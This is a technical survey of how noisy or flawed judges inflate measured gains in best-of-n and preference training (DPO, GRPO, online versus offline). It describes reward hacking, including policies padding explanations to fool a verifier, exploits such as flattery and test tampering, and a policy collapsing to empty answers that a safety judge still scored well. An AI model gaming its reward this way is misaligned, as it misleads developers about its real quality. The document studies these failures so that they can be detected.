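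A developer who regresses ratings on scores can use the scores to choose which responses to rate. If the relation is linear, rating extra high-scoring responses makes the slope estimate more precise without biasing it. If the relation is curved, the extra ratings reveal the curve. Choosing responses this way does affect a correlation, which changes with the range of scores in the sample. A sensible design is therefore to rate a random sample of ordinary responses and a set of best-of-n winners, then check whether the line fitted to the random sample predicts the winners' average rating.

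Training may also lead the policy to write responses unlike any in the sample. Responses with the same score can then differ in average quality depending on which policy wrote them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a direct test. They calibrate judge scores on a small labelled sample, then label a few responses from each new policy and check whether the calibrated scores are still right on average. In their experiment with five policies, the check correctly flagged a deliberately adversarial one. Applying this test to a preference-trained policy requires collecting some human ratings after training as well as before, because a slope measured only on the reference policy's responses is a forecast of how judge scores will relate to quality after training.

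### What averaging several judge calls buys

Averaging repeated scores reduces fresh noise and nothing else. With four independent calls per response, the fresh-noise variance in the running example falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the reliability of the averaged score rises from 0.50 to 0.59. For best-of-16 this gives:

| Judge calls per response | Judge gain | True gain | Persistent error | Fresh noise |
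|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 1.35 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0 |

The true gain rises by 0.10 and the inflation falls from 1.25 to 0.95. The persistent error in the winners' scores rises slightly, even though its variance is unchanged, because it has more influence on which response wins when there is less noise. Three extra calls per response give about two thirds of the improvement possible from averaging.

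The same 64 judge calls could instead score 64 responses once each, for a true gain of 1.66. This requires generating more responses and also raises the inflation to 1.66, so averaging is better mainly when generation takes a lot of compute or the reported gain must be close to the true one.

Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 votes matched the majority of 50 votes 95% of the time on average. The 50-vote majority is the judge's settled opinion, which may be wrong. For example, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used a judge to choose among 20 instruction prompts. With a judge that always preferred the more accurate prompt, their procedure found the best one by the fourth round. With Llama 3.3 as the judge on a geometry task, the leading prompt stayed around sixth to eighth place in accuracy however many comparisons they added. Llama was only slightly better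 than chance at telling which of two differing answers was right. Using a stronger judge helped, although adding votes had not.

### Auditing a judge before training against it

Human ratings are imperfect, so the cleanest evidence comes from a task where a program can compute true quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task, measures the errors of several judges on it, and trains a policy against each judge.

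The policy has to explain why a gate, a list of rules controlling what an AI agent may do, allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, which makes 124,416 possible requests. A program can check them all and list every minimal sufficient reason for any decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excess length or naming the wrong decision. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers.

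The researchers then degraded this exact verifier (their word for a judge that returns a training reward) in seven ways. To audit each version, they wrote probe texts with known citations, ranging from faithful explanations to ones padded with every feature. The audit measures selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counting as half. Under the normal model, this probability equals arccos(√reliability)/π, so the judge in the running example would prefer the worse response 25% of the time. The audit also records whether a verifier scores texts too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

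The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, started with a true reward of 0.731 on 96 test cases from gates it never trained on. The table shows its results after 150 training steps, with two values where the researchers did two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Lumps related features together | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
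| Missing one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
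| Outcome only: is the stated decision right? | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

The audit figures in the table come from a second audit, which the researchers ran on the training gates after these training runs. In the original audit, before training, the sufficiency verifier had almost the same selection error as in the second (0.208), and the outcome-only verifier's error was close to chance (0.504).

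The sufficiency verifier produced the most misleading result. At the end of the first run it reported a reward of 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Citing every feature always determines the decision, and this verifier doesn't penalise irrelevant ones, so one late explanation received the full score despite citing eight features, five of them irrelevant. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem. Not all of the final gap of 0.273 between the two rewards is inflation, since this verifier was probably scoring too high before training began.

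Random misreading had a different effect, which the paper calls dilution. At 15% and 30%, it left the policy worse than it started but created no false gain. The recall-only verifier and the one that misreads 15% of features had nearly identical selection errors, and their policies ended with similar true rewards, 0.692 and 0.678. But by the end of training, the recall-only verifier's score was 1.000 and the noisy one's was 0.515. A policy can learn to cite more features, but it can't learn to cause random errors. Inflation therefore depends on whether the error follows something the policy can do, and neither selection error nor reliability measures that.

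The outcome-only verifier failed for another reason. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all the sampled responses got the same score, and the policy learned nothing in those steps. The language-model judge did no measurable harm. It scored responses too high at the start of training (0.884, against a true reward of 0.731), but its selection error of 0.090 indicates that it seldom ranked a worse explanation above a better one. However, this was a single run, and the model only had to identify which features an explanation cited, after which a formula computed the score. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that assess quality as a whole.

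In the original runs, Arunkumar and colleagues found that the true reward lost relative to training with the exact verifier was roughly proportional to the selection error times the share of steps that produced any learning signal. The relationship fit quite closely, and its slope was 2.3 times as large for optimistic verifiers as for pessimistic ones. The size of the loss did not replicate in a second implementation. The sufficiency verifier reduced true reward in all ten comparisons, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. The researchers ruled out several technical explanations but did not find the cause. Optimistic verifiers again caused a larger loss per unit of selection error, by a ratio of 3.2 with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

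The study covers one kind of task and no model larger than 4 billion parameters. Training on nine sets of real access rules, with five more held out for testing, was inconclusive because the task was too easy. A developer can use this kind of audit to identify dangerous judges, but not yet to predict how much true quality a run will lose. The audit's results also depend on which probes it includes. The sufficiency verifier failed because the researchers had thought to include padded explanations. A developer auditing a judge of open-ended writing would have to guess in advance what a policy might learn to exploit.

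## Checking the prediction against experiments with a known true reward

Under the normal model, the judge's score and true quality rise together, and a constant share of the measured gain is real. Testing this requires a true score for every response at every selection strength, so researchers use gold judges instead of people. In their experiments, the true gain first rises with selection strength, as the model predicts, but often levels off or falls while the training judge's score keeps rising.

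### A large judge in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced the design that later experiments followed. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had fitted to human preferences, and treated its scores as true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels and used only the smaller models to select responses or train a policy. Scoring the results with both the smaller models and the gold model gave them a measured gain and a true gain at each selection strength.

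One of their examples shows both the method and its main weakness. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the training judge had 12 million parameters. Its top choice from 10 responses was "A sponge", which the gold judge scored at 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher but the gold judge scored at −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it chose a definition of a pothole, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

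A gold-judge experiment measures a smaller judge's error relative to the gold judge, but people may disagree with both. In one such experiment, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*) fitted a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to Reddit votes on short stories. The gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, which were stories written by people, not by a trained policy. If both judges overrate long answers, the experiment counts the extra length as true gain. Such experiments are therefore likely to understate the inflation that people would find.

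### A true gain that peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The normal model predicts a straight line for a policy trained with a KL penalty, and nearly one for best-of-n. The curves they found bend downwards:

best-of-n: true gain = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the judge and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, α is the initial slope and β sets how quickly the curve bends. The true gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is half of what it would be if the curve had kept its initial slope, and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

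The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula's coefficients improved smoothly as judges got larger. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the training judge's score and the gold score was almost the same. A KL penalty increased the inflation, since it raised the training judge's score at a given divergence without raising the gold score. Both findings come from a narrow set of runs, and the researchers warned that the second might depend on their training settings.

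They never found a satisfactory formula for the training judge's own score, so their curves predict only the true gain. A developer still needs the measured gain from the actual run to calculate the inflation.

### Reading the initial slope

Near the start, both judges' scores rise roughly in proportion to d, but the training judge's score rises faster. Gao and colleagues interpreted this difference in slope as selection on noise. In the running example, a policy trained with a KL penalty gains 1.79 points of score and 1.12 points of quality per unit of d. The ratio of quality gained to score gained is 0.625, the real share found earlier for such a policy.

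We can't read reliability directly from the published slopes because Gao and colleagues rescaled each training judge so that its score differences best matched the gold judge's preference probabilities. That rescaling already shrinks a noisy judge's scores, so the published slopes include part of the correction.

In the normal model, expected quality always rises with the score, so selection on noise can explain a lower slope but not a decline. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise is not normally distributed or something other than independent noise contributes to the decline. Both explanations are possible in principle, and they require different precautions.

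### Heavy-tailed error

Extreme scores are weak evidence of quality when the judge's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Suppose half the responses to a prompt have quality 1 and half have quality 0. The judge's score is the quality plus an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. The average error is 1.5, which cancels when we subtract the reference policy's average score. The scores have variance 1, of which quality contributes 0.25, so the reliability is 0.25.

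A good response needs an error of s − 1 to reach a score of s, while a bad one needs an error of s. The odds that a response with score s is good are therefore (s/(s − 1))⁴ to 1. They are about 5 to 1 at a score of 3, 1.5 to 1 at 11 and 1.04 to 1 at 101. Averaging over the winning scores gives:

| n | Judge gain | True gain | Real share of judge gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 47% |
| 5 | 1.07 | 0.33 | 31% |
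| 16 | 2.09 | 0.28 | 13% |
| 64 | 4.03 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 0.09 | under 1% |

The true gain peaks at five samples, when 83% of the winners are good. With more samples, the winners get worse while the reported gain keeps growing. Multiplying the judge gain by the reliability of 0.25 would underestimate the true gain at n = 5 and overestimate it fivefold at n = 64. *Whether or Where?* gives a formula for the rate of decline at large n. In this example, the true gain becomes inversely proportional to the cube root of n, so it halves each time n grows eightfold. Heavier tails make it shrink faster.

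A KL limit gives even less protection here than a limit on n. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers this case, and the same example illustrates it. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy 99.8% of the time and otherwise writes a response with a score above 1,000. The reference policy produces such responses about once in a billion draws, so the new policy makes them two million times as common. Because they are still rare, its KL divergence is only 0.027 nats, yet its average score rises by 3.0 with almost no change in quality. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, seven times as much, and gains only 0.44 in score. If the scores were normal with the same standard deviation, no policy with a KL divergence of 0.027 nats could gain more than 0.23.

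*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar contrast for heavy tails somewhat milder than these. The score best-of-n can reach grows only as a power of log n, whereas a KL penalty may not usefully limit the score.

There is little evidence that current reward models have such tails. Kwa and colleagues searched for nonsense strings that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would score very highly. The best string they found was so improbable under the reference policy that using it 1% of the time would move the policy more than 13 nats from the reference and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find worse strings, so heavy tails are worth checking for in a new judge, but they probably did not cause the fall in gold scores in 2022.

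The term "heavy tail" has a second meaning in this literature. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of each prompt's score distribution and selects less aggressively when the tail is heavy. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, and "heavy" means that many responses score near the maximum, so its rule is not a test for rare, enormous errors.

### Error that depends on the response

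Kwa and colleagues think the decline more likely happens because error and quality are not independent. In that case, selection can do harm even if the error is normally distributed with a mean of zero at every level of quality.

They give a small example. Quality has a standard normal distribution. The judge scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but for those with quality between −1 and 1 it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2. A response with a score of 2 then has an expected quality of 0.88. At a score of 4, expected quality is only 0.29, because an ordinary response with a lucky error is far more common than a response whose quality really is 4. (At still higher scores, expected quality creeps up towards 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip.)

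Something like this happens with real reward models. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses to each of 2,878 combinations of a mathematics or coding problem and a language model. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score but wrong answers had a wider spread. The difference in averages has more effect on which answer is selected when n is small, but the difference in spread has more effect when n is large, because it puts more wrong answers at the very top.

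If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

For one reward model on grade-school problems, the average score was −2.8 for correct answers and −4.0 for wrong ones, with variances of 0.49 and 1.4. These figures put the crossover near n = 22. This estimate is rough because the formula doesn't account for how common correct answers are, and the figures summarise many problems.

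Average accuracy can rise with n even while accuracy on some problems falls. With one reward model, accuracy over all the problems rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192, but on the problems where selection hurt accuracy, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Some fall is expected because these problems were chosen for it, but its size shows how much harm a rising average can hide. A developer with an answer key should check how accuracy changes with n on individual problems before raising n.

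The judge's error can also grow as the policy moves away from the judge's training data. Gao and colleagues expected this to be the main cause of the decline in their experiments, and hence of the β term. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data. The judge learns to reward length, and selection then produces answers longer than any in that data, where extra words no longer help.

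Lastly, a judge may have flaws that a policy can exploit deliberately or learn to exploit through training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such exploits, including padding, flattery, showy formatting and tampering with the tests that produce the reward. The padded explanations in the previous section's access-rule experiment are an example. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

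The decline also occurs with larger and more recent judges than the small ones of 2022. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories, using a judge of the same size that reasons before giving its verdict. The policy's gold Elo rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training. With a judge that gives only a verdict, the peak was 961. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, but they produced the lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. In both cases, accuracy on a fixed set poorly predicted how well a judge would work once the policy started to change.

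### How far a dataset can take a policy

A judge trained on more comparisons should withstand more selection. Gao and colleagues saw this but found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the achievable true gain grows as

√( min{ log M, K } )

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, where M is the number of labelled comparisons used to train the judge and K is the policy's maximum allowed KL divergence, in nats.

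Their theory assumes a large pool of possible responses whose true qualities are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. Each response in the pool is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A higher p means that labels collected on some prompts are more useful on others. The full bound is:

true gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways.

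The KL part uses a standard inequality relating a policy's average reward to its divergence from the reference. For normal quality, the inequality bounds the true gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The normal model gives the same ceiling for the judge's score.

The data part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others, so choosing an unlabelled response gives average quality. At best, the policy always finds the best labelled response that suits the prompt, and on average about 2pM labelled responses suit it. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m), which gives the second term after a small adjustment for prompts with no suitable labelled response.

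Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when M and K are large. The developer takes about √(2M) responses, uses the M comparisons to compare every pair, ranks the responses, and picks the highest-ranked suitable one. Noisy labels don't change the result for large M, because each response is in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

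The recommended divergence is the point where the two terms are equal, K = log(1 + 2pM). Below it, some of the information in the labels goes unused. Above it, more divergence can't raise the ceiling on true gain, although the judge's score may keep rising. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 10,000, the useful limit is 5.3 nats, or about best-of-545, and the true gain can't exceed 3.26. Doubling the data raises the limit by 0.69 nats, which doubles the useful n but raises the ceiling on the gain by only 6%.

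Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule can't supply the limit by itself, but it can help a developer extrapolate from one dataset to a larger one. After using human ratings to find where the true gain peaks with the first dataset, the developer can allow about 0.7 nats more for each doubling of the data. This is an inference from the theory, and Aouad and colleagues didn't test it directly.

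They tested the height of the peak. Their gold judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the training judges had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The reference policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt. They trained judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score that each judge reached.

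For the smallest judge, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) line fit nearly as well when an idealised form of KL-penalised training replaced best-of-n. It fit slightly less well with sampled noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold judge's actual preference. The theory assumes that quality is normally distributed, which was wrong for the four prompts examined, where gold scores were skewed towards low values, but the line still fit well.

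The exact form remains uncertain. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest judge and fit slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels, but the square root fit the larger judges better. Under either formula, the returns to more data diminish quickly, which matters more to a developer than which formula is right. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. The researchers used the gold scores to choose the best n for each judge, so a developer could reach the peaks only by knowing when to stop.

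The bound describes the best possible use of the labels, so it doesn't predict the decline beyond the peak. A judge that used the labels perfectly would give each response its expected quality, so its scores would not mislead selection. Real judges do worse because they extrapolate beyond their labels. The theory also requires the developer to choose all the pairs before learning anything about their quality, as in a fixed offline dataset. Aouad and colleagues leave open how much more a policy could gain if its developer chose new comparisons based on the results of earlier ones.

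## Comparing offline and online training

Given the same preference labels, online training usually produces a better policy than offline training. It probably also inflates the measured gain more in absolute terms when the same frozen judge labels the data for both. The evidence for this is indirect, because researchers have mostly compared only the true gains. Which method inflates the gain more also depends on who labelled the offline pairs and whether the judge changes during the run.

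### What each pipeline selects

| Pipeline | What it selects | Selection strength | Use of the judge | Errors the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labelled pair per prompt | The better of two stored responses | n = 2, once | Once per pair, or never if people label | Labellers' recurring mistakes |
| Best versus worst of n | The highest and lowest scorers among n stored responses | n, once, at both ends | One score per response | The judge's persistent errors |
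| Online DPO | The better and worse of a few responses from the current policy | Small n, at every step | At every step | Persistent errors, including those on unfamiliar responses |
| Group-based reinforcement learning | Every response, weighted by its score relative to the group | No cutoff, at every step | At every step | The same, with more weight on extreme scores |
| Repeated rounds with new labels | Depends on the method used within each round | Limited by the length of each round | A refitted judge in each round | The current judge's errors, and labellers' recurring mistakes |

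In the running example, when the judge compares two responses (n = 2), the average gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 1.60 points in score and 0.80 in true quality. The judge chooses the worse response in 25% of pairs. If the developer draws five responses and pairs the highest scorer with the lowest, the score gap rises to 3.29 and the quality gap to 1.64, and the worse response is chosen in about 8% of pairs. With 200 responses, the gaps are 7.77 and 3.88, and the worse response is chosen in fewer than one pair in a thousand. Persistent error makes up 30% of the score gap at every n. Stronger selection therefore makes the labels more accurate, but the policy still learns quality and persistent error in the same proportions.

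Online methods select weakly at each step but repeat the selection many times. Tang and colleagues ran online training for 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, so a single frozen judge labelled 128,000 pairs. A random error in one of the judge's scores affects only one update, but a persistent error pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

Group-based methods such as GRPO also depend on the size of a score. In the version that Lanchantin and colleagues used, each response's weight is its score minus the group's average, so three responses with scores of −1, 0 and 4 get weights of −2, −1 and +3. If the 4 is an overestimate, a larger overestimate would have given that response more weight. Once DPO has a pair, it uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the error doesn't affect the label.

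### What goes wrong offline

An offline dataset stores each label permanently, including any fresh noise in it. In the running example, averaging away the fresh noise before labelling would reduce the share of wrong two-response labels from 25% to 21%. A policy can memorise an accidental mistake about one prompt, but the mistake has no pattern that carries over to other prompts. Accidental mislabelling should therefore lower the true gain without raising the judge's score for fresh responses, much as random misreading did in the access-rule experiment. A recurring mistake, such as a preference for length, does carry over, whether a judge or human labellers make it.

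Offline training has another problem, which would remain even if every label were right. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the labelled responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains one pair, in which A beats B. A policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 makes A twice as likely as B. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91, which nearly always answers C. The two policies have the same loss, although the first is 0.05 nats from the reference policy and the second is 1.81 nats away. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, the loss leaves the policy undetermined on responses outside the data.

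In their simplified analysis, a training step doesn't affect responses that are missing from the data, but real networks share parameters between responses, so a step can affect them. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the probability of a response similar to the winner also rose, but the probabilities of many winning responses fell when they trained on many pairs. Tang and colleagues saw the same fall in all their runs, and it was steepest offline. Much of the lost probability can go to responses that nobody has labelled.

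The resulting decline looks like over-optimisation of a reward model, even though no reward model takes part. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's own summaries. Its win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the curves well. (A quadratic in the square root of KL did about equally well.)

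Policies with weak penalties often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Training had not yet repeated any pair, so repeated training on the same labels can't explain the decline. Larger models declined less, and the largest barely declined with the IPO loss. IPO sets a target for the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

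A developer can't rely on training statistics to spot the peak. A DPO policy's implicit reward is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a policy's win rate and how often this reward ranked the preferred response first. Training loss didn't predict win rate any better. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent the decline.

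In a 2025 reply, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues attribute over-optimization to the way offline losses limit drift. They approximate the loss near the start of training as a term that widens the preference gap plus a squared term that restrains it. When the pairs come from the current policy, the squared term pulls the policy back in the same direction as a KL penalty would. With pairs from the reference policy, it does so only while the two policies are close, and once they diverge it can even push probability toward responses outside the data.

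Their remedy is to divide the current policy's probability of each response by the reference policy's, multiply the two ratios together, and weight the pair's loss by the result, up to a cap. If both responses have become half as likely, the pair has a quarter of its original weight. In summarisation runs with a gold judge and a weak penalty, ordinary DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while the reweighted version stayed level or kept improving.

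Part of this success comes from doing less training. As the policy moves away from the stored responses, their weights and the resulting updates shrink toward zero, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping. The method can keep a policy from moving into regions without labels, but it can't show what people would prefer there.

### Online training usually gives the larger true gain

In 2024, Tang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of online and offline training, using the IPO loss for both. Their four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The policies and training judges had 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the gold judge had 11 billion. The gold judge labelled the offline pairs and supplied the labels used to fit the frozen judge for the online runs.

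Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its win rate peaked higher on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. In both regimes the win rate rose and then fell. The researchers had tried many more settings for the offline runs, so better tuning is unlikely to explain the online lead. The offline policy got worse by the gold judge's standard even though it had trained on the gold judge's own labels, so the smaller judge's mistakes played no part in that decline.

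These win rates measure only true gain, since the gold judge compared every policy with a fixed opponent. The online curve would look the same even if the training judge had heavily overrated the online policy, so we can't tell from this comparison whether online or offline training inflates measured gains more.

Tang and colleagues then investigated why online training did better. They saved all the pairs from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset, where it nearly closed the gap. Light shuffling did no harm. Training offline on responses from a finished, high-quality online policy barely helped, but pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked much better. A policy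 apparently learns most from comparisons between responses that it is likely to write at that point in training.

With a simpler loss that only imitates the winning response, offline training matched online training on the chat dataset and did slightly better at high KL. On some tasks, online training's lead also shrank slowly as policies got larger.

Math problems allow a comparison of online and offline training with almost no judge error. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards from an answer checker, so exploiting a flawed reward model can't explain its gains. Accuracy on the Math500 benchmark rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.7% with online DPO and 58.1% with GRPO. It reached 58.9% when the model generating the responses was refreshed only once every 100 updates, so the responses don't have to come from the latest policy.

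For open-ended instructions, the same researchers labeled responses in every regime with one reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and used GPT-4 to judge the policies on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO, 83.1% with online DPO and 75.2% with GRPO. GPT-4 may have some of the same preferences as the reward model, so part of online training's larger lead here could be error that both judges share.

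In theory, online training can also outperform offline training without any judge error. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a small example in which online DPO reaches a policy with a higher true reward than offline DPO. The two methods differ only in where their training responses come from.

### Varying the selection directly

The normal model implies that best-versus-worst pairs should improve as n grows, because fewer of them would be in the wrong order, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) did not find this in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They used four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they drew n responses from the starting policy, with n between 5 and 200, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on the highest and lowest scorers. Performance on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or fell as n grew, although one of the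 four models improved slightly before declining.

To find out which end of the range caused the problem, they drew 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in the scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. For each of the four models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 pairings of these points. The best results usually came from a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three percentage points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairings with narrow gaps did badly. The win rate was 34.6% when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above it.

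The trouble came mainly from the rejected response. When Xiao and colleagues took the chosen response from all n samples but the rejected one from a random five, performance rose steadily as n went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for one model at the end. With 400 samples, this method had a win rate of 49.1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 42.0% for their implementation of best-versus-worst.

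A plausible reason is that the worst of several hundred responses is obviously broken, so the policy learns little from avoiding it. Best-versus-worst pairs did produce the lowest training loss, which fits this explanation, although the researchers also suspected overfitting. Choosing the top scorer from up to 200 responses, by contrast, still helped in most cases. The results don't show how much the reward model overrated the trained policies, because an outside judge scored them.

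Developers can also select prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate the variance of predicted preference probabilities across pairs of responses to the same prompt. They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so training on a prompt changes the policy little if all its responses are about equally good. In one experiment, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better benchmark results than training on the full dataset.

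Judge error adds to the spread of scores, and in the running example it accounts for half of their variance. Choosing the prompts with the widest spread will therefore favour prompts on which the judge makes large errors, as well as those on which the responses really differ. The benchmarks don't measure this risk. A developer who uses this rule should estimate the judge's reliability again on the selected prompts.

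Active selection has been less successful online. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random with actively selected pairs in online DPO, using the same number of labels for each and several models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active procedure first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It had no consistent advantage in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did sometimes prevent a collapse in benchmark accuracy. With Gemma-2B and a safety judge, average accuracy stayed level under active selection but fell by 9.6 points with random pairs, with enormous variation between runs.

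The procedure selects on the policy's own probabilities, so its failure is weak evidence about selecting more strongly on judge scores. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. They tested only one active method, and other methods might do better.

### Training online against a frozen judge

In the same experiments, the choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of pairs. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to be harmless, using random pairs and one of two reward models. With an older, weaker reward model based on DeBERTa, the policy's win rate over its starting point reached 98%, but its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 5.3 points. With the stronger Skywork model, the win rate was only 61% and accuracy rose by 1.2 points, so choosing between these runs by win rate would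 have selected the policy that lost accuracy.

The paper describes the evaluating judge in two ways, but according to its experimental setup, each win rate comes from the judge used in that setting. If so, the win rates are measured gains. Benchmark accuracy is only a rough check on true gain, because a policy can become more harmless while losing some general knowledge. The responses are clearer evidence, since one policy trained against the DeBERTa model answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

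The most extreme inflation occurred when Gemma-2B was trained against the safety judge. Its average response shrank from 206 characters at the start to 4 at step 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. The judge may have scored empty responses well because they are harmless. This case shows why developers should read some of the responses. Checking the average length or the share of empty responses would have revealed the failure long before the end of the run.

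Gao and colleagues expected a judge to become less accurate as a policy's outputs moved away from the judge's training data, and Tang and colleagues observed this. On pairs from the online policy, the training judge agreed with the gold judge less often as the run went on. A correction based on the judge's reliability before training would therefore overestimate the true gain by the end of such a run.

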